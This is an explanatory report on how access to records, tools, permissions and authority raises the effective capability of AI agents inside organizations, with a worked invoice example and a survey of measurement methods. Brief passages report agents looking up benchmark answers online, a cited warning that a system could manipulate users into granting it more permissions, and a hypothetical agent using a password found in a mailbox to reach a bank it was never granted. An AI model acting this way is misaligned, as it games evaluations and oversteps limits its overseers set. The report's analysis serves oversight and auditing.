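# How access to private data and tools raises the effective capability of AI systems inside organizations

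## How an AI system is connected to an organization

An embedded AI system is an AI model that an organization has connected to its own records, software or equipment and uses over time. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Once a company connects it to the accounting software, the same model can find an unpaid bill and, if the company also permits payments, pay it. *Access* is everything the organization connects to the system, and *effective capability* is what the system can reliably achieve with that access. This matters to AI safety because effective capability can rise, for good or ill, without anyone training a new model.

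Such a system is usually an *agent*, a model that runs in a loop, requesting actions, receiving their results and choosing the next step. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey drew 1,719 responses between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and that 12 percent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management and 3 percent in manufacturing. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show how much of a company's systems the agents can reach.

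### What a model cannot know by itself

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous body of text, most of it public, and then fixes them. A *base model* is this trained model without documents, tools or permissions. (The term can also mean, more narrowly, a model that its developer has not yet tuned to follow instructions.) Any fact the model did not learn in training has to reach it through its *context*, the text it receives as input when it produces an answer.

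Most of a company's purchase orders are missing from a model's weights because they are private and the developer never had them. Others are too recent, like an invoice that arrived this morning, which is newer than any model's training data. *DRBench* (2025), a set of test tasks from ServiceNow Research and several Canadian universities, distinguishes between the public and private facts that a business question tends to need. The requirement that groceries have a traceability plan is public and may well have been in a model's training data, but the cost of such a plan for a particular grocer is private. *DRBench* hides private facts like this in emails, chat logs, slide decks and spreadsheets, among plausible but irrelevant ones.

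### Retrieval

A company can give a model access to its records through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which doesn't change the model's weights. Most of the work in RAG happens before anyone asks a question.

First, software builds an index by splitting each file into short passages and computing an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes a service whose passages are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlap by 400 tokens, so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one of them.

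When a question comes in, the software computes an embedding for it too and ranks the stored passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. In OpenAI's example, the query "When did we go to the moon?" has no words in common with a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, but the two score 65 percent on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with the query but scores only 28 percent. The software adds the top passages, ten by default and fifty at most, to the model's context with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

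Matching by meaning works poorly for exact strings such as invoice numbers. For these, Microsoft's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* recommends keyword search, and it reports the best results from running both kinds of search together. When a question has several parts, a single query may retrieve passages for only one of them. Microsoft's *Agentic retrieval overview* describes a newer pipeline in which a language model first breaks the question into smaller queries, which the search engine runs in parallel. In all these variants, if the decisive passage ranks below the cut-off, it never enters the context, and the model answers as though it did not exist.

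### The tool-call loop

Retrieval only adds text to the model's context. To act on anything, a model needs tools, which are pieces of software that it can trigger by writing a request in a fixed format. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The *harness* (also called a scaffold) carries out the requests. It is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its context and runs its loop. One round of the loop goes as follows.

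1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the arguments the tool takes, for example a tool that looks up a purchase order by its number.
2. The model produces, in place of an answer, a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the operation.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
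5. The model either requests another tool or writes its final answer, which ends the loop.

The model sees a tool's description and results but not its code, so the harness controls everything the model learns about the company's systems while it works. The harness is also the natural place for the company to log a request, hold it for approval or block it. The loop is the same whatever the tool does. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists looking up a customer's account details and issuing a refund as examples of tools. In both cases the model only writes a few lines of structured text, and the software that runs them carries out the lookup or refund.

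The choice of harness can change results considerably. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from real agent sessions at an AI startup with more than 100 employees, where staff upload files and expect finished documents back. The same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, scored between 0.62 and 0.64 out of 1 under three harnesses and 0.458 under a fourth, called Hermes. Judging by the logs, Hermes probably more often stopped the model's scripts at approval checks or cut long outputs short before the model had written the file. Adding tools doesn't always help, because every tool description takes up room in the context. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

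### APIs and the Model Context Protocol

Most tools rely on an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. An accounting system's API, for example, lets other software use the system without going through the screens that people use. If a system has no API, an agent can still use its screens through tools that control a desktop or browser.

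Every API has its own format, so developers used to write a separate connector for each system they wanted a model to reach. In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets developers "build against a standard protocol" instead (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). An organization places an MCP server in front of each system. The server publishes a list of tools, and any AI application with an MCP client can call them. A sample call in the project's blog post on its July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), names a tool called "search" and passes it the word "otters"; a call to an order database would look much the same. The post reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the official development kits. Automated builds inflate download counts, so the figure is better evidence of developers' interest than of the number of companies with working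 connections.

### Credentials and permissions

A server uses a credential, such as a password or a key, to identify a caller, and permissions to determine what that caller may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how the two work together. If an agent's client requests a file without a credential, the server returns an error that names the permission required, such as "files:read". The user logs in and approves the access, an authorization server issues an access token, and the client attaches that token to every later request. If the agent then tries to change the file, the server returns a second error, which names "files:write", and the client can request a token that includes that permission. Under the specification, clients should request only the permissions their task needs, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. Implementing authorization is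 optional.

The token covers only the connection between the client and the MCP server. The server must also identify itself to the database behind it, and Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) notes that the MCP specification does not cover this step. A careless developer can therefore give the server one powerful database key and let every user's agent work through it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six kinds of party in a typical deployment, from the user to the downstream systems, and they often belong to different organizations. He adds that agents on long tasks may need more privileges as they work, and these permissions can outlast the task.

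An agent's access also depends on whose account it uses. According to Microsoft's *Agent identity*, an attended agent works on behalf of a logged-in person and can reach only what that person may reach and has agreed to share, while an unattended agent has its own credentials and permissions. Microsoft's *Key concepts* gives examples of unattended agents that monitor network logs or carry out scheduled maintenance with no human involved. A junior clerk's attended agent inherits the clerk's limits, whereas an agent with its own account has whatever permissions an administrator assigned to it, which may be a combination that no single employee holds. Separate accounts also have advantages for control, which according to Microsoft's *What are agent identities* include distinguishing agents' operations from those of staff and keeping agents out of the most critical security roles.

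### Four kinds of access

What an organization connects to an AI system falls into four kinds.

*Information* is whatever the system can read, such as contracts, emails and sensor readings. *Tools* are software the system can run, such as a search engine, a programming environment or the accounting program. *Actuators* are devices or accounts through which the system's output changes something outside the computer or commits money, such as a robot arm or a bank account. *Authority* is the standing to act for the organization. For example, a supplier ships goods because it believes the order comes from the company, regardless of who or what typed it.

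One connection often gives an agent several things at once. A mailbox holds information, and it also lets the agent write to customers in the company's name. Authority is the easiest to overlook because it may not correspond to any software. Two agents may have the same technical permission to send email, but if the company has told its suppliers to treat messages from one of them as binding, only that agent can commit the company. Authority is also part of an agent's *position*, which is the access and reliance it would lose if the company removed the agent, and is distinct from what the agent is able to do.

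### One invoice, five grants

A hypothetical example shows what each kind of access makes possible. A manufacturer orders 400 valves at €18.00 each, for a total of €7,200, but the supplier's invoice is for €7,560. An accounts clerk asks an AI system what to do about it. The model stays the same throughout the example.

**No access.** The model can list the usual causes of such a mismatch, such as a price change, freight charges or a typing error, and draft a query to the supplier, but it cannot tell which cause applies. If the clerk pastes in both documents, it can work out that the unit price has risen by exactly 5 percent, to €18.90, but not whether the supplier was entitled to the increase. Someone would have to know which other document to paste to settle that, and Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) warns that copying by hand "risks leaving out important context". The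 clerk must also carry out every further step. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user of a model without tools as becoming its hands.

With **read access to records**, the agent can now search them. A keyword search on the order number finds the order, dated 28 May, and the delivery note, dated 9 June. A search by meaning finds the contract, which applies the price on the day of delivery, and a supplier email headed "adjusted conditions", which announces a 5 percent price increase from 1 June. The invoice is therefore right and the order is out of date, and the agent has solved the clerk's problem without changing any records.

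Finding the right records can be difficult even when an AI system has access to them. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a fictional company's records, because real customers' records are confidential. The agents used a single credential to reach simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack through MCP, and the simulators refused any attempt to change data. Nine models each answered the same 33 questions three times, and their accuracy ranged from 42.4 to 76.8 percent.

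**Code execution** is useful when the agent has to check many records rather than a single invoice. If the clerk wants to know how many other orders have the same fault, the agent can write a script that compares all 1,900 order lines for this supplier with the invoices and delivery dates. The script might find 31 more orders with the old price, as well as four lines on which the supplier charged the June price for valves delivered in May, an overcharge nobody asked about. Reading 1,900 lines through the context a few at a time would have been slow and prone to error.

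**Write permission.** With write permission, the agent corrects the price on the order to €18.90. The accounting software then matches the order to the invoice, and the invoice goes to the person who approves payments. When the agent could only report to the clerk, the clerk could check its answers on screen for mistakes. Now, if the agent misreads a contract, it can enter a wrong price in the company's books, and colleagues who never saw its reasoning will rely on that price. If the agent uses the clerk's account, it can change only the orders the clerk can change, but with its own account it might be able to change every order in the company.

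**The right to pay** lets the agent instruct the bank to transfer €7,560. It adds the bank account as an actuator and gives the agent authority to commit the company's money, so the agent can take the case from query to settlement with no person involved. The agent can now both alter an order and pay against it. Accounting controls commonly divide these powers between employees, because a person with both can raise a price and send the difference to an accomplice. A wrong price in the order system takes a minute to correct once somebody notices it, but to recover a wrong payment, the company has to ask the recipient to send the money back.

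## Base capability, effective capability and position

The system that paid the valve supplier ran on the same model as the one that could only list possible reasons for the price difference. It had become more capable in one sense, because it could now settle an invoice, but not in another, because nobody had trained the model further. Separating these two senses requires explaining what it means for a model to be able to do something.

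### Succeeding when it tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on the philosophy of human abilities to define capability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that approves or rejects invoices at random will get many of them right, but it has no ability to check invoices. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task. For a harmful ability such as producing hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

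Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, so "tried" doesn't imply a will or an intention. They also propose a behavioural test. A model that reads the valve contract and the €7,560 invoice and then approves the invoice may have compared the prices, or it may approve any invoice it is given. To find out, someone can lower the permitted increase in the contract from 5 to 3 percent, which should change the answer, and then reword the question, which should not. If only changes relevant to the price affect the answer, the model is trying to check the price, even if it miscalculates.

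Success also depends on circumstances, which Harding and Sharadin call background conditions. These include the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking each next word from the model's scores, and any outside program that retrieves documents or runs code the model writes. On their definition, a model has an ability if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. This is sensible for prompts, because a badly worded question can hide an ability that a better one brings out. But the definition doesn't specify which resources the model may use. If background conditions can include the manufacturer's contracts and a bank account, the definition implies that the bare model was always able to settle the valve query and make payments.

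To find out what a model can do in a particular deployment, Harding and Sharadin recommend holding fixed whatever the deployment holds fixed and varying only the rest. Users of a website chatbot, for example, typically control only the prompt. The same rule gives exact definitions for a system inside an organization.

Let *C*(*M*, *A*) be the set of tasks at which a model *M* reliably succeeds when it tries, with access *A* and the best prompts anyone has found. *Base capability* is *C*(*M*, 0), where 0 means no documents beyond the question itself, no tools and no permissions. *Effective capability* is *C*(*M*, *A*) for the access the system actually has. The gain from access is the set of tasks in *C*(*M*, *A*) but not in *C*(*M*, 0). Access can also cause losses, for example when an agent has too many tools. Every model runs inside some surrounding software, called a harness, so a fair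 comparison changes only the access and keeps the rest of the harness the same.

A system's *position* consists of its access and authority in an organization and the extent to which people and procedures depend on its work, all of which it would lose if the organization removed it. A model that nobody has connected to anything has no position, however capable it is. A weak model with permission to pay any bill has a strong position and could lose a lot of money, even though it has little effective capability as an accountant.

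### Affordances, and what a system could do with them

Much of the safety literature describes access in terms from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), which Apollo Research developed to work out what auditors of AI systems should examine. The framework defines a system's *affordances* as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to it, such as an internet connection. The number of people a system deals with and the guardrails around it also affect its affordances.

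Sharkey and colleagues then distinguish three sets of capabilities. *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any affordances. *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it has no contextual capability to do so until someone loads it onto a computer. *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. In their example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it could browse the web, it could find a calculator.

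In the valve example, an agent with only read access has an absolute capability to pay the supplier, because it would succeed if it had a bank account. Payment is also a reachable capability if the mailbox it searches contains an old message with the password to the bank's website and its tools let it log in there, even though the company never granted it payment rights. Payment is likewise reachable if an administrator would grant those rights on request. Reachable capability therefore depends partly on how careful other people are, which makes it the hardest of the three to establish by testing the system alone.

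Effective capability is close to contextual capability, but it also requires the system to succeed reliably. An evaluator measures a model's base capability by removing all access, whereas absolute capability allows for every conceivable kind of access. Because absolute capability already allows for any new affordances, Sharkey and colleagues can hold that adding them leaves it unchanged while a system's contextual and reachable capabilities grow.

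The framework's classification of documents can be confusing. It counts a retrieval database as part of the AI system, along with certain prompts, because both strongly influence what the system can do. If the manufacturer loads its contracts into such a database, it has changed the system. If the agent looks up the same contracts in the company's archive through a search tool, the archive seems to be an affordance. The clerk gets the same answer either way, so the definition of access used here covers both arrangements.

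Capability also differs from *propensity*, a system's tendency to behave in one way when it could behave in another. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, usually refused requests for harmful content, but users could trick it into producing such content. If an agent is authorized to make payments and never misuses that authority, its payment record alone would not show whether it lacks the ability to commit fraud or has the ability but no tendency to use it.

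Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, apply this vocabulary to the loss of human control over AI in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They call capabilities and propensities intrinsic factors, and they base their policy proposals on extrinsic factors because researchers understand those better. The extrinsic factors are deployment context (the intended use and the surroundings), affordances and *permissions*, which authorize a system to use its capabilities through its affordances. An email tool is an affordance, and a rule that a person must approve every outgoing message restricts the agent's permissions. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions, which would be another way to turn a reachable capability into a contextual one.

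Other authors use the same words differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines capabilities as the actions an agent can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has, including business transactions and official communications. It counts the agent's components, including the language model, as affordances. When the manufacturer grants its agent the right to pay, the agent gains a capability in this sense, but an affordance in the sense used by Sharkey and colleagues. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this confusion. For every test, it lists the system's identity, such as its architecture, parameters and version, separately from its operational context, which covers tools, settings and the budget of text or queries.

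### Two tests for position

A calculator and the right to sign contracts are both extrinsic in the sense of Stix and colleagues, but the signing right gives an organization much more control over a system. Two tests can separate such cases. The *portability* test is whether the gain would stay behind if someone moved the system to another organization, along with its harness and any files it could copy. The *revocability* test is whether someone other than the system can take the gain away without changing the model. A gain that meets both conditions clearly belongs to position.

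| What the system has | Does the gain stay behind? | Can someone else revoke it? | Part of position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No, since any workplace can supply one | Yes, but it is easy to replace | No |
| Password | Yes | Yes, with a reset | Yes |
| Customer database | Yes, except for copies | Yes, except for copies | Yes |
| Skill file the agent wrote | Only the part specific to the company | Yes, if the company controls every copy | Partly |
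| Weights fine-tuned on company data | Only the part specific to the company | Only by withdrawing the model | No, it is a new base model |
| Staff who trust the system | Mostly | Slowly, and at a cost | Yes |

The portability test has to apply to the gain in capability rather than the object that provides it. An agent can take a password anywhere, for example, but the password works at only one company, and that company can change it.

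A customer database is clearly part of an agent's position as long as the agent only queries it. Once the agent exports the customer list, the copy becomes a portable asset. The company can close the agent's account but cannot recall the copy, which a competitor could also use. A right to export data can therefore have more lasting effects than a right to read it, even if both reveal the same records.

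A *skill file* contains written instructions for a kind of task, which the harness loads into the agent's context when the task comes up. Suppose the agent has written one about price differences. Its advice to compare the order date with the delivery date would help at any manufacturer. The agent could also take along a note that a particular supplier announces price increases under the heading "adjusted conditions", but the note would be worthless elsewhere. Even though the agent wrote the file, the company can delete it if it is in the company's storage and nobody has copied it.

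*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text, here the company's own. It changes the weights, so by the definitions above it produces a new base model with its own base capability. An administrator cannot revoke a fact in the weights the way they can revoke a password, but the company can go back to the old model. A fine-tuned model may also have memorized the supplier's price list without learning how to check prices. Harding and Sharadin would say that it lacks the general ability to check prices but has an ability specific to a deployment in which it never encounters a price outside the list.

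Employees' trust in the agent is the hardest case for the revocability test. It does not carry over when another company deploys the same model, unless employees there have heard good things about it, but no administrator can switch it off. Managers can order employees to start checking the agent's work again, but employees may keep accepting it out of habit or lack of time. The company can therefore revoke this part of the agent's position only gradually, and the rest becomes harder to revoke as employees depend more on the agent.

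### Surgeons and analysts

Researchers have asked a similar question about people, which is how much a worker's performance depends on the firm. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. Patients at a hospital were less likely to die if their surgeon had recently performed more operations there, but more operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. General practice cannot easily explain this, because surgeons take their skills and memories to every hospital. Familiarity with particular colleagues, equipment and routines is a more likely reason. Doctors may also refer more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon already gets good results, which could produce part of the pattern. If familiarity is the reason, the surgeons resemble the agent with its note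 about "adjusted conditions", because they can take their experience anywhere but some of it helps them in only one place.

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied the performance of 1,052 star financial analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When a bank hired a star from outside, the performance of both the star and the group the star joined fell sharply.

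*Can They Take It With Them?*, by Groysberg and Nanda, used data from the same years to compare different kinds of move. On average, analysts' performance fell immediately after a move and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was worst for those who went to a weaker firm or left their team behind. The published version adds that analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years. Those who joined a better firm or brought colleagues with them had no significant decline.

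These analysts chose when to move. A star who leaves after an exceptionally good year would probably do worse the next year even without moving, which may account for some of the average decline. This less easily explains why the size of the decline depended on the new firm and on whether colleagues came too, although better firms may also be better at picking analysts who are still improving.

The analysts' results also show that anyone applying the portability test has to specify the destination. CBS News' *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, a summary of the research, attributes 30 percent of a star's performance to the individual and 70 percent to the company, yet it reports that performance falls by no more than 20 percent after a move. Both claims can be true only if the new employer replaces most of what the old one contributed.

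The same holds for an AI system. Suppose that an agent settles 10 percent of invoice queries with no access and 80 percent after a year at the valve manufacturer. On its first day at a similar manufacturer, with equivalent permissions, it settles 55 percent. Access at the valve manufacturer therefore adds 70 points, of which 45 could come from any similar employer and 25 depend on this one. The 25-point difference between the two employers measures how replaceable the position is. The agent would lose all 70 points if the manufacturer removed it and nobody else connected it to anything.

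### Is the line arbitrary?

One objection is that every capability is relative to an environment, so any line between a system and its position is arbitrary. Even a model without documents or tools needs chips, electricity and someone to write the prompt. Harding and Sharadin themselves call the choice of a model's boundary "largely conventional". They identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat even the software that splits text into tokens as a background condition. They also suggest that whatever stays the same in every evaluation of a model should count as part of the model. Under this rule, if all laboratories began to test their models with a web search attached, search would become part of base capability, although no model had changed. A sufficiently complex harness would likewise turn the old model into a new one.

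The objection is right that evaluators could count the calculator as part of the model or as something outside it, and two reports that choose differently will give different figures for the same system. The two tests are still useful because they help predict what happens when someone copies the model, moves it or closes its accounts, which does not depend on where evaluators draw the boundary.

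A thief who copies the weights of the manufacturer's model gets its base capability, including anything the manufacturer has trained into it, but not the trust that leads a supplier to ship valves on the agent's word. A competitor that licenses the same model can expect roughly the 55 percent the agent achieved on its first day elsewhere, not 80 percent. If the manufacturer revokes the agent's authority to make payments, the payments stop that afternoon, but the model's knowledge of accounting remains in every copy. A developer who tests the model before release, without the company's records and accounts, learns little about what it will be able to do there. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision to expand a system's affordances, even when the model stays the same.

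Portability and revocability are matters of degree, and a prediction has to account for the degree of each. The manufacturer can cancel a password within a minute, but it may hesitate to do so until it has retrained clerks who have stopped checking invoices, which may take months.

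## How the gain from access is measured

The 70-point gain from access at the valve manufacturer is invented. To measure a real gain, a researcher runs the same model under two conditions that ideally differ only in access, then chooses a unit for the difference in performance. The conditions determine what the figure is evidence of, and the unit can affect which of two gains looks larger.

### With and without access

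The simplest design tests a model on the same tasks without a tool and then with it. The weights stay the same, so training cannot explain a difference in the scores. But an agent with a search tool usually also receives longer instructions, writes more text before it answers and gets more chances to correct itself. Any of these can raise a score, so a careful comparison gives both versions the same agent loop and the same limit on text.

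*Beyond Direct Gains*, by He, Dai and colleagues, examines a similar problem with hints for undergraduate mathematics. A hint's content may help a model, but the model may also react to any text laid out like a hint, or to plausible information that doesn't apply to the problem. The researchers therefore tested five conditions on 2,000 problems: no hint, the format of a hint alone, a helpful hint, a misleading hint and a wrong fact. The manufacturer could run a similar test by giving its agent the valve contract in one run and another supplier's contract in the next. If both contracts improve the agent's answers equally, the improvement doesn't come from the terms of the valve contract.

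Access can also let an agent look up a test's answers instead of working them out. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe HAL, a public comparison of AI agents. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found in the logs that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and looked up the answer there. In a comparison with and without web search, this would appear as a gain from access, although it would be worthless to an employer.

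### With the right documents in hand

To measure the gain from access to information, researchers can compare two more precise conditions. In the *closed-book* condition, the model gets only the question. In the *gold-document* condition, it also gets the documents that contain the needed evidence, which for the valve invoice would be the order, the delivery note, the contract and the supplier's email. The difference between the scores measures how much the documents help a model that doesn't have to find them.

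An agent that searches for itself will usually score between the closed-book result and the result with the gold documents. Suppose the model correctly answers 10 of 100 invoice queries closed-book, 55 when it searches the company's records, and 85 with the gold documents. The records can then raise its score by up to 75 points, and its own searches achieve 45 of those. The other 30 are lost to imperfect searching, and a better search engine might recover them without any new access.

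The closed-book score includes lucky guesses and any facts the model memorized in training, so it is not a pure baseline. This matters less in tests built on private company documents, which the model cannot have read. The score in the gold-document condition overstates what the model could do with the archive alone, because whoever selects four papers from an archive of thousands has already done part of the work.

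### One model in two harnesses

Many published comparisons keep the same model but change the whole harness. HAL has such results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of the tasks in the SWE-Agent harness but 34 percent in HAL's general-purpose harness. OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium reasoning, fell from 46 to 12 percent.

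Changing the harness usually changes several things at once, including the tools, the instructions, the handling of old context and the number of steps allowed, so a gap in scores between harnesses cannot be attributed to access or any other single component. Leaderboards may also run models at different times or with different settings. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, avoided some of these problems by registering the study in advance and holding the tasks and conditions fixed. The study tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning, with three attempts per question. The largest effect, which was not typical, was a difference of 28 percentage points in one model's accuracy between harnesses, which shows that large gaps can remain even with better controls.

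With several models and several harnesses, a researcher can separate their contributions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this with the equation

score = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *ε*

where *μ* is the average of all scores, *α* is the model's average distance from it, *β* is the harness's average distance from it, *γ* is the interaction (the extent to which a harness suits one model better than another) and *ε* is the variation between repeated runs.

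The four HAL scores above, for example, average 40. Sonnet 4.5 averages 11 points more and GPT-5 11 points less, while SWE-Agent averages 17 points more and the general harness 17 less. Adding these differences to the overall average reproduces every score exactly (40 + 11 + 17 = 68 for Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-Agent), so the interaction is zero. The harness accounts for about 70 percent of the variation, if one ignores noise between runs. Including a third model, OpenAI's o4-mini, would produce an interaction, because its score fell by nearly 48 points when it was switched from SWE-Agent to the general harness, compared with 34 points for the other two models.

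### Units

The *percentage-point* difference is the simplest measure, and it translates directly into work done. A gain of 34 points means 34 more faults repaired per hundred. But a model that starts at 90 percent can gain at most 10 points, however good its new tools are.

A *ratio* divides the new success rate by the old one. It exaggerates gains from a low base, since a rise from 1 to 3 percent counts as a tripling, and it is undefined when the old rate is zero. It also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. An agent that improves from 90 to 99 percent succeeds 1.1 times as often but fails a tenth as often.

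*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. The scale is symmetric between successes and failures. An improvement from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.04 and one from 94 to 95 percent adds 0.19, which reflects the view that the last few points are harder to gain. Log-odds are unstable near 0 and 100 percent, where one or two tasks can change them a great deal.

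The two HAL models gained the same number of points from the move to SWE-Agent, but not the same amount in other units:

| Unit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (34% to 68%) | GPT-5 (12% to 46%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 34 | 34 |
| Success rate, new divided by old | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Failure rate, old divided by new | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Log-odds | 1.4 | 1.8 |

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 gained the same number of percentage points, but GPT-5 had the larger proportional increase in successes, while Sonnet 4.5 had the larger proportional drop in failures. Their gains also differ when measured in log-odds. Whether a harness "suits one model better" can therefore depend on the unit used to measure the gain.

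*Cost at equal accuracy* is the price of reaching a given score in one setup divided by the price of reaching it in another. Calculating it requires results at several levels of spending, because two setups rarely get the same score. It usually includes only the fee for running the model, not what the company paid to connect its records.

The *solved set* is the set of problems that a system answers correctly under a given condition. Its growth most closely matches the definition of the gain from access as the tasks a model can do only with access. Accuracy alone can hide losses. If an agent answers 40 of 100 queries without a tool and 60 with it, it may have kept all 40 and added 20, or it may have added 35 and lost 15. In the second case, the agent needs closer supervision because it now fails at work it used to do. Researchers have to repeat each task several times to count such changes,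 since a model can pass once and fail the next time by chance.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain on a programming test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed converting both into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute generally makes models better at many tasks, so it can serve as a common unit. Calculating the *compute-equivalent gain* of a tool, or of any other enhancement added after training, takes four steps.

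1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If a tool raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and an unaided model needs five times the compute to score 50, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers trained each model optimally, so that neither could have reached the same score with less compute.

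Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from results in earlier papers and ran no experiments themselves. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), could use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, Toolformer's translation tool brought no significant improvement, so the gain was about 1.

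| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost of running, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: five tools | More than 20 on some tests, 1 on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: a web browser | More than 13 on one test | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieval of similar text | More than 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Less than 3.3% | Less than 1.1 |
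| LATS: an agent that tries and revises many solutions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to reason in steps | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |

Epoch AI's summary of the study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reports a typical gain between 5 and 30. These results are for models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since trained many models to use tools and to reason in steps, so the unaided model in step 1 is now a different kind of system.

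Davidson and colleagues also had low confidence in each individual estimate. When they re-estimated the gain from chain of thought with data from other models, seven of eight tests gave values between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the method produced a meaningless 0.05. Part of the earlier, higher figure came from a family of models whose largest member had too little training for its size, which made enhancements to the smaller models look better by comparison.

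Where no larger model was available for comparison, the compute-equivalent gain was sometimes estimated by fitting a curve of score against training compute. If a score rises by *b* points each time compute grows tenfold, an enhancement that adds *g* points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 to the power *g*/*b*. For LATS on a question-answering test, *g* was 39 and *b* was 15, which gives about 400. But *b* came from only two models, and their training compute is an outside estimate. If *b* had been 20, the gain would have been about 90. Under this formula, a gain can be enormous because the enhancement works well (*g* is large) or because extra training hardly helps on that test (*b* is small).

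Researchers who introduce a technique may choose tests on which it does well, which could raise the figures further. The gain can also change with model size, so a value measured on a small model may not apply to a large one.

Private records are an extreme case of small *b*. No amount of extra training on public text would teach a model the price clause in the valve contract, so *C′* does not exist and neither does the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about browsing the web and storing memories, which a model alone cannot do at any size. The measure suits tools such as a calculator, which replace something a bigger model could do by itself, but it cannot capture the value of access to a bank account.

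### A hundredfold difference in cost

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues returned to the question with newer agents in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They used HAL's public results for 18 models, most of which had run in both a general-purpose harness and one designed for each benchmark. In the general harness, the model carries out every action by writing Python code.

In the strongest cases, switching from the general harness to a specialized one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with progress in the models themselves, which they estimate lowers the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold per year. The best switch therefore cut costs about as much as two years of model progress.

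A regression on only the benchmark and the logarithm of the price explained about 52 percent of the variance in accuracy, measured in log-odds, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Adding which harness was used improved the fit more than adding which model was used.

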